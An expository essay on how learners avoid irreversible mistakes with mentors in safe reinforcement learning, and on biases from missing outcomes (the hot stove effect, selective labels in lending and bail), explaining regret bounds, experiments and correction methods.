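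The third reduction derives a reward bound from the safety bound without changing the algorithm. This is surprising, because a forager who eats nothing will never poison herself but will starve. It works because the learner sees only the mentor's actions, not rewards or risks. Its behaviour therefore can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, so the safety bound holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the similarity assumption.

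Catastrophe can mean being outside some set of states, such as those in which the forager is well fed. The bound then implies that at any moment the learner is at most 0.03 less likely than the mentor to be in that set. This holds for every set, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being in different states lowers the learner's reward by at most 0.03 per step on average. Its wrong actions in those states lower it only slightly more. The total regret is at most $T+1$ times the total added risk. That risk shrinks as $T$ grows, so the regret grows more slowly than $T$.

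For this step, similarity has to apply to where actions lead as well as to how dangerous they are.

### What the guarantee costs

For states described by $n$ numbers, the theorem bounds the regret by

$$O\!\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\,(d\log T + 1/\sigma)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ measures how random the states are. The exponent follows from the reductions. The number of mistakes grows like $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ and the risk from each shrinks like $T^{-2/(2n+2)}$, so the total risk shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Multiplying by $T$ gives the power in the theorem. The number of questions has the same exponent, with a factor that also depends on how far apart the states are.

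After a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms in the regret, this gives:

| Numbers needed to describe a state | Exponent | Average regret per step | Share of steps with a random question | Threshold $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 0.53 | 53% | 0.28 |

With ten dimensions, the learner asks at random in more than half of all steps, and it asks additional questions about unfamiliar states. The logarithm weakens the guarantee further. If it is included and the other factors are 1, the regret bound for one dimension rises to about 0.44 per step. For ten dimensions, the bound doesn't fall below 1, the most a learner could lose per step, until the run exceeds $10^{44}$ steps.

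Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large $n$ and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, because the learner has to cover the whole space of states with questions. They suggest that starting with recorded examples could help a lot. They also note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for worlds in which every mistake is recoverable. So the weak bounds probably come mainly from the number of dimensions, and irreversible errors add little difficulty once the learner can ask.

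### How a learner can surpass its mentor

A forager who sees only which mushrooms her aunt picks will never find out that her aunt leaves the tastiest ones behind. A learner that also sees rewards can do better than its mentor, even if it relies on the mentor for safety.

Kosoy requires that the mentor, whom she calls an advisor, never take an action that leads into a trap, and that in every state it have at least a small probability of taking the action that is best in the long run. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier approach needed a much better mentor, whose most likely action was always the best one.

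Suppose the aunt never picks a poisonous mushroom but chooses at random among ten edible kinds. If her niece always asked her, the niece would eat only as well as her aunt on average. But the niece learns that each kind her aunt picks is safe, so in time she can pick the best kind every day.

Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each consisting of a possible world and a possible mentor. At intervals it picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that world. Before each action, it checks the action against every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If the mentor would never take that action under even one of them, the learner lets the mentor act instead. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, every action that passes this check is safe.

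With a planning horizon of a million steps, and ignoring all other factors, Kosoy's bounds are about 0.03 for average regret relative to the best policy and about 32 for the number of requests for help. But the other factors are large. With ten hypotheses, one of these factors alone is about 32, which makes the regret bound too weak to guarantee anything at that horizon. The proof also requires a finite number of states, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many.

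Mentee, the agent of Cohen and colleagues that left its exploration to a mentor, can handle any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It has beliefs about both the world and the mentor's policy, and asks when it expects the mentor's actions to change them. Its probability of deferring to the mentor is

$$\beta = \sum_{m\ge 1} \frac{A_m}{m(m+1)}$$

where $A_m$ is the average, over all $k$ from 0 to $m-1$, of $\eta V_{m,k}/m$ or 1, whichever is smaller. Here $V_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control, and $\eta$ sets how readily it asks. The weights $1/(m(m+1))$ add up to 1, so $\beta$ is a weighted average over lessons of different lengths. Looking back $k$ steps makes it likelier that the mentor stays in control long enough to finish a lesson.

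Mentee has a finite amount to learn. If it kept expecting to learn at least some fixed amount from the mentor, it would keep asking, and would eventually learn more than there was to know. Its probability of asking therefore falls to zero, and Cohen and colleagues prove that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. When it doesn't ask, Mentee takes the action it believes is best, and they acknowledge that this could still destroy it if it generalises badly.

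In their simulated grid, the mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.75 at each step. On average over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor in 6.7 per cent of steps and collected more reward than the mentor did. So a learner can get its knowledge of the traps from a mentor with no other skill and learn the rest itself. But the experimenters told the mentor where the traps were, so the test doesn't show how anyone could find that out.

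### Fear of anything new

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) protect the learner even when it follows its own plans. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent's prior also allows a huge loss, $-L$, where $L$ is now the size of the loss. Once the agent regularly gets good rewards, trying something new can improve them only a little but, under its prior, could bring the huge loss. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. It also lets randomly chosen mentors take over at intervals to learn from them.

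Suppose something happens for the first time, and the agent assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to worlds where this event brings the huge loss forever. With $L=2{,}000$, its expected value is at most $1 - 2{,}001/1{,}000 = -1.001$, so a mentor takes over. The dogmatic prior works in much the same way, but it made the agent useless through fear of an imaginary punishment, whereas here a mentor can disprove the fear by causing the event without harm.

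The paper proves that if $L$ is large enough, the agent's own plans never cause a given event before a mentor does. The required $L$ doubles with each extra bit in the length of the shortest program that recognises the event. The agent also performs nearly as well as the best mentor, or better, in all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. But mentors are in control for much of the early period. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1 per cent, the paper's schedule still has a mentor in control about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps.

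Ebtekar and Cohen note that a mentor only needs to know some safe action, not recognise every dangerous one. However, the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it also avoids harmless achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. The agent isn't computable, and it might build a successor that lacks the same restraint.

### Small differences that matter

Two mushrooms can be equally dark even though one has a ring on its stem and is deadly. If the forager measures similarity only by darkness, the two are identical to her, and she may eat the deadly one without asking. No value of $L$ makes the assumption true in this case.

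Plaut and colleagues answer a similar objection with an example from X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped just above 3 mm, they say, a better description of the X-rays would treat the two spots as very different. They add that the learner only needs to be able to measure how far a new case is from the nearest relevant old one, and doesn't need to know this description or the value of $L$.

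This reply is mathematically correct, but whoever designs the measure still has to know that 3 mm matters, or that a ring does, which is part of what the learner was supposed to get from the mentor. The forager could record everything about each mushroom, including its ring, gills and smell. But every feature adds a dimension, and with ten features she would ask her aunt about more than half of the mushrooms. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs something like a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has yet built.

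### Where the mentor's knowledge comes from

The aunt may know about the ringed mushroom because a chemist found a poison in it, or because a neighbour died. In the second case, the aunt's advice protects her niece but doesn't undo the neighbour's death. Kosoy replies that for any task people can already do, the necessary knowledge exists, and the challenge is to transfer it to the algorithm.

I see no problem with that for surgery or driving, where people have already learned the dangers by getting hurt, and the lesson from one accident can protect any number of later learners.

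That reply doesn't cover a new chemical or a new kind of machine, whose dangers nobody has encountered. Somebody has to work out those dangers from theory, test for them on something expendable, or take the risk.

A learner can also repeat mistakes that its mentor doesn't know about. Suppose the aunt regularly eats a mushroom that slowly damages the liver, and nobody has noticed the connection. Her niece will eat it too, and the niece's regret will be zero because she does exactly as well as her aunt. In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. Their bounds would still limit how quickly a learner with a worse mentor becomes unsafe.

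Cohen and colleagues point out, though, that a mentor who can't recognise a danger may still avoid the actions that lead to it, because they are complicated and unfamiliar. The aunt may not know what grows in a valley she has never visited. Her niece is safe from whatever grows there if she keeps to her aunt's paths, but may not be if she starts looking for better mushrooms by herself.

The learner can also put its mentor in unfamiliar situations. Ebtekar and Cohen's mentors have to take over after other policies have acted, and the paper leaves open how feasible it is for them to stay safe from there. A good pilot may not be able to save a plane that an autopilot has already put into a spin. There may also be too few mentors. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every AI system can have a human supervisor as the number of systems grows, so their agent abstains instead of asking.

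Cohen and colleagues suggest parents as another model. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she can break an arm but not her neck. They let her learn a good deal for herself, rather than answering every question in advance, before she has to judge which unknown risks are too dangerous to take.

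## A person who stops trying after early bad luck

A learner can miss out on a good option even when nobody forbids it and no mistake is permanent. Someone who has a bad first meal at a restaurant may never go back. If the kitchen was only having an off night, she will go on believing that the restaurant is bad, because she no longer eats there. Unlike the simulated rover, which had no measurements from ground it never visited, she has one misleading measurement of the restaurant.

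A learner who stops trying an option after early bad results can keep underestimating it indefinitely. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. They showed that a habit of repeating whatever has worked is enough to produce aversion to risk and novelty, which people often attribute to temperament.

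### Why low estimates last

If the diner's first meal is better than usual for the restaurant, she overrates the place, goes back, and learns from later meals that she was wrong. If the first meal is worse than usual, she underrates the restaurant and stays away, so she never learns that its food is usually better.

Suppose a risky option pays 3 or loses 1 with equal chance, so it is worth 1 per try on average, while doing nothing pays 0. A person keeps trying the option as long as the average of her results is at least 0, and gives up for good once it falls below. Let $q$ be the chance that she ever gives up. Half the time she loses 1 on the first try and stops. Otherwise she has 3 points, and her total has to fall by 4 before she stops. It can fall only one point at a time, and the chance of ever losing one more point is $q$ at each stage, so

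$$q = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 q^4$$

The equation also holds for $q=1$, but her total tends to grow, so the smaller solution is the right one, about 0.544.

About 54 per cent of people end up permanently avoiding the better option, most of them after a single try. Each of them correctly reports that she lost on average. The other 46 per cent keep trying it, and their averages approach 1. Across the whole group, the mean final estimate is about −0.05, although the option is worth 1.

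Early good luck doesn't have the same lasting effect. If the option instead pays 1 or loses 3, it is worth −1 per try on average. Half the people start with a win and overrate it, but because they keep trying it, with probability 1 each of them eventually sees her average fall below 0 and stops.

### Trying less often

Sometimes bad luck only makes people try less often. A firm disappointed by one university's graduates may still hire a few when it can't fill its places otherwise. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that estimates still come out too low when a bad start only reduces sampling.

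In his example, an option's true average payoff is 0 and individual results have a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples. She takes ten more if their average is positive and one more otherwise, then averages all the results. After a first average of 1, the final average is typically about 0.17, because ten new results dilute the early luck. After a first average of −1, it is typically about −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but a bad start counts four times as much in the final average. Over all starts, the mean estimate is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end up below the true value.

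The general result follows from one line of algebra. If $u$ is the true average, $\bar x_1$ the average of the first samples, and $w$ the share of all samples that they make up, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{final average}] = u + \mathrm{Cov}(\bar x_1, w)$$

When a learner samples more after a better start, $w$ is small after good starts and large after bad ones, so the covariance is negative for any distribution of payoffs. The bias reverses for a learner who samples more after a bad start, such as an inspector who retests only the machines that fail.

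A learner who samples less but never stops will eventually get the right answer. Someone who has stopped altogether won't.

### A reasonable belief can still be wrong

A person who loses money on an option once and concludes that it is worth −1 is making a mistake, because one result is very weak evidence. A Bayesian learner avoids this mistake by starting from a prior and updating it only as far as the evidence justifies.

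Denrell shows that Bayesian learners are unbiased on average, since the mean of their final beliefs equals the mean of the prior, but that most of them end up below that mean. He simulated learners who again took two samples and then ten more or one more, for options whose true values were equally likely to be above or below 0. When the noise had the same variance as the true values, 53.4 per cent finished with a belief below 0. When it had five times that variance, 57.7 per cent did. Learners with low beliefs have less data, so their beliefs stay fairly close to the prior, while those with high beliefs have more data and can move further away. Many slightly low beliefs therefore balance a smaller number of very high ones.

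A rational diner can also work out when to give up. Suppose half of all new restaurants are good, and a meal at one of these is worth 3 or −1 to her with equal probability. A meal at any of the others is always worth −1, and eating at home is worth 0. After $n$ bad meals and no good ones, the probability that the restaurant is good is $1/(2^n+1)$. Another visit will probably disappoint her, but one good meal would prove that the restaurant is good, and she would then gain 1 per visit on average. The next visit is worth making if she could use that knowledge on more than $2(2^n-1)$ later evenings. This threshold is 2 evenings after one bad meal, 6 after two and 62 after five.

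If she has 50 evenings, she gives up after five bad meals in a row. A good restaurant has only a 1 in 32 chance of starting that badly, so she is much less likely to abandon one than someone who follows the running-average rule. When she does give up, she correctly thinks there is a 1 in 33 chance that the restaurant is good, since about one in 33 diners with the same experience has found a good restaurant. That diner misses out even though she reasoned perfectly, and she can't learn that the restaurant is good without going back.

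### Showing people what they turned down

If the pessimism comes from missing results, showing people the results of the options they reject should prevent it. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) tested this in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* with a computer game about beans. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles, and each kind always added or removed 10 units of energy. In the first experiment, 88 students saw a bean's effect only if they chose to eat it. When they later sorted the beans from memory, they recognised 77 per cent of the bad beans but only 61 per cent of the good ones. Players who ate a bad bean by mistake learned that it was bad, but if they wrongly thought a good bean was bad, they avoided it and didn't discover their mistake.

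In the second experiment, with 208 students, some players also saw what each rejected bean would have done. They recognised good and bad beans equally well, while the players without this information again did much worse on the good ones. If bad results simply made a stronger impression, the players who saw every result should have shown the same gap. It made no difference whether the instructions described the goal as winning points or not losing them.

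Players also tended to judge beans they had never seen before as bad, even when they saw the effects of the beans they rejected, so missing results don't explain everything.

Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues describe a similar comparison in *Trust as a personal resource*, using a trust game. A player can keep $10 or send it to a stranger, who then receives $40 and either returns $20 or keeps everything. Sending the money pays on average if more than half of strangers return the $20. About three quarters do, but people usually guess a much lower share.

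Participants watched videos of 56 strangers and decided whether to trust each one. Some never learned how the strangers had behaved, some learned this only for the strangers they trusted, and some learned it for everyone. Afterwards, only the last group had lost its pessimism. *Why So Cynical?*, the original report, claims only that full information reduced the pessimism. Participants were already too pessimistic before the first video, so the experiment shows why such a belief lasts but not how it began.

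A learner can also get stuck without bad luck, by paying attention to too few features. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes an experiment in which 101 people played beekeepers who could harvest a hive or leave it alone. The bees differed in four ways, such as number of legs and body pattern, and only one combination of two features was dangerous. Harvesting a friendly hive paid 2 cents, and harvesting a dangerous one cost 10.

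Suppose the dangerous bees are those with six legs and stripes. A beekeeper who notices only the legs finds that half of the hives with six-legged bees are dangerous. Harvesting one would lose her 4 cents on average, so she sensibly avoids them all. But then she never gets the results that would teach her to look at the stripes.

| | Saw results only for hives they harvested | Saw results for all hives |
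|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in a later test | 71.5% | 81.5% |
| Estimated share of dangerous hives (true share 25%) | 35.8% | 28.2% |

The difference in the estimates could be chance (p = 0.055), but the difference in correct choices was clearer (p = 0.017). People who saw only their own results were also more likely to choose as if just one feature mattered. In a computer simulation of the task, the bias disappeared when the simulated learner got the same number of results from randomly chosen hives, so the bias came from which results were missing rather than how many.

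Rich and Gureckis also mention evidence that people may fill in a missing result with the one they expected. Someone who refuses to trust a stranger might then remember him as another cheat and become more confident in a belief she hasn't tested.

### Bad luck or short memory?

People also tend to judge an option by a few recent results, which usually don't include rare events. This tendency can look like the hot stove effect, or hide it. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, tried to separate the two by repeating three of Barron and Erev's problems. In each problem, 42 Japanese students chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons and saw only the payoff of the button they pressed.

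| Better button | Other button | Chose the better button, earlier study | Chose the better button, Fujikawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points with 80% chance, otherwise 0 | Always 3 points | 63% | 48% |
| 4 points with 20% chance, otherwise 0 | 3 points with 25% chance, otherwise 0 | 51% | 55% |
| 32 points with 10% chance, otherwise 0 | Always 3 points | 28% | 22% |

The problem in the top row is the most useful because the two explanations predict opposite choices. The better button's bad result is rare, so someone who looks at only a few results will probably see 4s and prefer it. Someone who stops pressing it after a bad result will prefer the safe 3. In the bottom row, both explanations predict a preference for the safe button. Fujikawa concludes from the 48 per cent in the top row that the two tendencies roughly cancel out, and that the hot stove effect is stronger than the earlier study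 suggested.

This is fairly weak evidence, because the comparison is between different people in different laboratories. Individual results in that problem also ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Two students never pressed the better button, so a bad experience with it can't explain their choices.

Other experiments have failed to find the effect. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert ran two experiments with options that changed over time, and the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. This could be because people have a reason to return to an option that may have improved since they last tried it. Rich and Gureckis also say that the effect of bad luck with a single option is surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. The asymmetry follows mathematically from giving up early, but people don't always give up that easily.

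### Getting people to try again

One remedy is to react less to each result. Suppose a person starts with the correct estimate of 1 for the option that pays 3 or loses 1, and moves her estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. If the fraction is 0.6, one loss takes her estimate below 0 and she stops. If it is 0.1, it takes seven losses in a row to make her stop. If she goes on forever, she will still eventually have a bad enough run to stop, because the influence of her old results fades. A smaller fraction delays this.

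Denrell derived a condition for learners who don't always pick the option that looks best. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, apply it to a choice between a certain payoff of 1 and a risky one that averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. If $\alpha$ is the fraction by which the learner adjusts her estimate, and $\beta$ measures how strongly she favours the option that looks better, she ends up preferring the safe option when

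$$\alpha(\beta+1) > 2$$

With $\beta=7$, a learner with $\alpha=0.5$ comes to avoid the better option, while one with $\alpha=0.1$ comes to prefer it. A lower $\beta$ can also help a learner overcome this avoidance, because she chooses less strictly and sometimes goes back to an option she thinks is worse.

The simulations in *Cautious Exploitation*, a study of how organisations learn, suggest that slow adjustment works better than deliberate exploration when results are noisy. Deliberate exploration matters more when there are many options and a single try shows how good each one is, as in Edison's search for a light-bulb filament.

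A person can also commit to a number of tries before judging an option. If she tries the option that gains 3 or loses 1 ten times before applying her rule, her chance of ever giving it up falls from 54 per cent to about 8 per cent. But she would have to do the same with bad options. On the one that gains 1 or loses 3, her original rule never leaves her more than 3 points down, while in ten compulsory tries she would lose 10 points on average. Denrell and March likewise point out that slow or imprecise learning protects good options from hasty rejection but also makes people persist with poor ones.

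Other people's experience can replace some of these tries. In the example, a newcomer who averaged everybody's final opinion would get −0.05. If she averaged every try by a large group, she would get about 1, because the people who gave up contribute few tries and those who continued contribute many. Online reviews are often closer to final opinions than to a record of every try. As Denrell notes, buyers avoid products with poor reviews, so those products get few new reviews that could correct the old ones.

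Even seeing what others choose can help. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier ran an experiment in which 185 people chose alone and 400 chose in groups of two to eight. Group members saw one another's choices but not their earnings. In the tasks where a risky option was the best, people who gave more weight to others' choices took more risks. In the model the researchers fitted to these choices, copying brings some disappointed people back to the risky option, and a few good results then keep them there. The effect was modest, and most people still chose the safe options. In a task where the risky option was worse, copying also led people to take more risks, which cost them money.

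Seeing what others earn doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a person who copies the highest earner will often copy someone who took a bad risk and got lucky.

### When to stay away

Another try is worthwhile only if the learner can use what she finds out. A tourist who has a bad meal on her last evening has no reason to try the restaurant again, even if her opinion of it is unreliable.

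Whether to take a risk also depends on how much a person could lose. In the trust game, a player who sends her money gains $10 if the stranger is honest and loses $10 if he isn't. If she stood to lose $90 instead, she would need at least 90 per cent of strangers to be honest. With three quarters honest, she should keep her money, even if she knows the true figure. *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, in Psychologie Aktuell, reports that some researchers think people underestimate how trustworthy strangers are because too much suspicion may have done less harm than too little. But a person can be careful without holding a false belief, and an accurate belief is more useful when the stakes change.

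The strongest reason to stay away is that the next try could be fatal. For the diner with 50 evenings, the chance to try again after one bad meal is worth about 13 points. But if that meal had caused a severe allergic reaction, and another might kill her, she should not go back even for 1,300 points. She may have reacted to something the kitchen rarely uses, in which case she will avoid a good restaurant for the rest of her life.

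She might still find out more if she can make the next try less dangerous. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* lists such precautions among the factors that affect how likely the hot stove effect is. A cook who can turn the stove off, for example, can safely go near it again.

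## A bank that never sees how refused borrowers would have repaid

When a bank refuses a loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Its accounts show the losses from borrowers who default, so it can count its bad approvals, but it can't count the applicants it refused who would have repaid.

Researchers call such data selective labels because they include outcomes ("labels") only for the cases that a decision-maker approved. A judge who jails a defendant before trial likewise never finds out whether he would have turned up in court if released. In lending, applicants also affect which outcomes get recorded. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that a lender sees whether an applicant repays only if it approves her and she then accepts the terms, a choice that probably depends on things missing from the lender's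 records.

### What 600 loans reveal about 1,000 applicants

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 540 of those borrowers (90 per cent) repay. If none of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, the repayment rate among all 1,000 is 54 per cent. If all of them would have, it is 94 per cent:

$$\frac{540+0}{1000} \;\le\; \text{repayment rate} \;\le\; \frac{540+400}{1000}$$

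More data of the same kind won't narrow this range. If the bank handles a million applications the same way, it still refuses 40 per cent of them, so the range is still 40 percentage points wide. The bank can't tell the two extremes apart as long as it sticks to its rule.

The bank can learn more by approving some of the refused applicants at random. Suppose it approves 20 of them, and 70 per cent of the refused group would repay. It should expect about 6 defaults, and its estimate of the group's repayment rate will have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/20}$, or about 10 percentage points. If 14 of the 20 repay, the bank's estimate for all 1,000 applicants is 82 per cent, with a standard error of about 4 points. Halving the standard error would take about 80 loans in total, of which about 24 would default.

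If the bank earns $10 on each repaid loan and loses $40 on each default, it needs a repayment rate above 80 per cent to make money. The 20 loans then cost it about $100 on average. But if 90 per cent of the refused applicants would repay, the bank gives up $2,000 for every 400 people it turns away.

Twenty loans are too few to reliably distinguish a true repayment rate of 70 per cent from one of 80 per cent. The average can also hide a profitable group. If half of the refused applicants would repay 95 per cent of the time and the other half 45 per cent, the average is 70 per cent, but the bank should still lend to the first half. It would have to make many more loans to find out who belongs to that half.

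How much a lender should spend on such loans depends on how many later applicants it can use the results for. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) weighs the cost of learning against future gains. It finds that, for a lender that can't tell its applicants apart, the best approval threshold becomes stricter as results accumulate, so a new lender should approve loans more readily than an old one.

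### Models trained on approved borrowers

Many lenders first screen applicants with a scoring model trained on past borrowers. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) checks such models against an unusual set of loans from Monedo, an online lender. Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants in Spain at random, including people it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66 per cent fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39 per cent of those Monedo had approved in the usual way.

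A lender that tests its model only on borrowers it has approved before will overrate it, because earlier scoring has removed many of the worst risks. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a model chose borrowers, learned from their results and chose again, for 500 rounds. Judging by past borrowers, about 1 per cent of the loans it approved would go bad. Among new applicants, the figure was 21 per cent. On one characteristic, no approved borrower fell in the range where applicants were most common.

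The model improved as more results came in, but it never performed as well as a model that also had data on how the refused applicants would have repaid. On average, its share of bad loans was about 6 percentage points higher.

Lenders have tried many ways of filling in the missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine corrections on Monedo's data, using the random sample as the test, and only four ranked above simply ignoring the refused applicants. These are the results for three of the approaches, with each model approving the 20 to 40 per cent of applicants it considered safest:

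| How the model treated refused applicants | Loans that went bad |
|---|---|
| Ignored them | 23.9% |
| Assumed that all would default | 31.4% |
| Guessed outcomes only for carefully chosen ones | 22.1% |

The third approach, which the paper introduces, leaves out the refused applicants who differ most from approved borrowers, since guesses about them are the least reliable. It also leaves out the most similar ones, since they add little.

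Kozodoi and colleagues had more success predicting how well a model would do. They gave each refused applicant a random outcome, using probabilities from a past scoring model, and averaged over many draws. This cut the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. The old scores act as a prior belief about the refused applicants, and they happened to be good enough here, but Monedo could confirm that only because it had made the random loans.

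### Two reasons why reweighting can fail

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving some members more weight. If a bank approves one in ten self-employed applicants, it can count each approved borrower ten times. This works only if approved and refused applicants with the same recorded characteristics would repay similarly, and if every kind of applicant has some chance of approval.

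*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs both conditions to calculate exactly how well an algorithm could perform. If the people who made the original decisions knew things the algorithm can't see, the paper can offer only a range for some measures of performance. Lending staff can have such knowledge too. Kozodoi and colleagues mention applicants whom staff turn down because of a court judgment, against the scoring model's recommendation. If the records leave out the judgment, the approved applicants will look the same as the refused ones but be more likely to repay.

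The correction also requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of approval. If the bank never lends to the self-employed, it has no self-employed borrower to count ten times. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew.

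### Apple tasting

The theory of how many bad loans a bank must make to learn whom to trust is named after a person who can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. *Apple tasting* (2000), by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, describes a learner that accepts or rejects one item at a time and gets feedback only on those it accepts. The learner tries to make as few mistakes as possible, counting both bad items accepted and good items rejected. Alon and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a packer tastes only the apples he throws away.

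Imagine that 10,000 people from thousands of occupations apply for loans. Everyone in one occupation would repay and everyone else would default, but the bank doesn't know which occupation it is. The bank could suffer thousands of defaults if it lends to the first applicant from each occupation, but if it never lends, it could turn away thousands of good borrowers.

*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) describes a compromise similar to a method from the original study. The bank refuses the first 100 applicants from each occupation and lends to the next one. If he defaults, it rules out his occupation, and if he repays, it lends to everyone in that occupation from then on. It therefore refuses at most 100 good borrowers. Each default comes after 100 refusals in the same occupation, so 10,000 applicants can produce at most 99 defaults. For $T$ applicants, the bank refuses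 the first $\sqrt{T}$ from each occupation and makes at most about $2\sqrt{T}$ mistakes, so the share of applicants it misjudges shrinks as $T$ grows.

The main result of Helmbold and colleagues, as Chase and Mehalel report it, covers any list of $n$ candidate rules of which one is always right. If nobody adapts the items to the learner's choices and $n$ is at least $T$ (but not astronomically large), the best achievable number of mistakes on average is, up to a constant factor,

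$$\sqrt{\frac{T\log n}{\log (T/\log n)}}$$

With a million rules and 10,000 items, this is about 145. A learner that saw the quality of every item could follow the majority vote of the rules that had made no mistakes so far. It would make fewer than 20 mistakes, because each mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining rules.

Chase and Mehalel also prove that a learner with apple-tasting feedback can learn every class of rules that it could learn with full feedback. Missing results make learning harder but not impossible, if the learner may sometimes accept a doubtful item. A safety constraint that forbids all doubtful loans removes that option.

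Randomness helps when no rule is perfect. Suppose the best rule makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then for the classes of rules that Chase and Mehalel call hard, a learner that makes some of its choices at random can keep its mistakes to about 200, while one that never does may make about 1,000.

### Learning from lenient judges

A court can hardly release defendants at random to see what they do. But many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. A lenient judge's records therefore include some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and show what they did after release.

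Suppose two judges each receive 100 randomly assigned defendants, and "failure" means missing a court date or committing a new crime:

| | Released | Failures among those released | Possible failures if all 100 went free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 60 | 9 (15%) | 9 to 49 |
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 (20%) | 18 to 28 |

Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance differences, so the lenient judge's narrower range also applies to the strict judge's defendants.

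Researchers can also use these records to test an algorithm. From the 90 people the lenient judge released, they jail, on paper, the 30 the algorithm ranks as riskiest. That leaves 60, as many as the strict judge released, and the records show how each of them behaved. If only 6 of them failed, the algorithm did better than the strict judge, who had 9 failures. The researchers don't have to guess any outcomes, because the algorithm doesn't release anyone the lenient judge jailed.

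Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced this method, called contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), both the 2017 paper and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, used contraction on bail records to show that algorithms can outperform some judges. In the 2018 paper, a simulation for New York City suggested that an algorithm could cut crime, which here includes missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime.

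The comparison is misleading if the lenient judge handles shoplifters and the strict judge handles armed robbers. It also depends on the judges having similar information. Suppose the lenient judge notices which defendants have a relative in court who will look after them, and the records don't mention this. She may then have jailed the 10 most dangerous people for reasons that aren't in the algorithm's data. The algorithm benefits from her judgement in the test, but it might release some of those 10 if it made the decisions alone.

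Researchers can also use differences between judges to estimate what would happen if everyone were released. In the example, the failure rate rises from 15 per cent when a judge releases 60 people to 20 per cent when a judge releases 90. If the trend continues in a straight line, the rate would be about 22 per cent with all 100 released. This estimate assumes that the trend continues smoothly, which is a safer assumption when some judges already release nearly everyone. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) use the near-random assignment of New York bail judges to correct for missing outcomes, and report that this makes their algorithms' predictions more accurate.

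### When no judge releases a certain kind of defendant

If every judge jails everyone accused of a certain crime, there is no data on what those defendants would have done if released. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' agreement in place of the missing outcomes. If different experts would consistently reject a case, the method records it as one that would have ended badly.

I think this is reasonable when the experts have learned about the danger elsewhere, like a forager whose neighbour died from eating a mushroom. It is much riskier when they have learned only from one another. Judges who share a mistaken belief about some group will all jail its members, and a model trained on the filled-in outcomes will reproduce their mistake.

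*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares five ways of handling jailed defendants' missing outcomes and argues that each reflects a slightly different idea of justice. One method counts every jailed defendant as someone who would have missed his court date, which treats the judge's suspicion as evidence against the defendant. Leaving these defendants out assumes that judges jailed them for reasons unrelated to risk.

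*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but go unseen from outcomes that never happened. An e-mail in the spam folder is either spam or not, even if nobody opens it, but a refused applicant never had a loan to repay. She might have managed to repay $50 but not $5,000, so a bank that wants to know how refused applicants would have repaid first has to specify the loan.

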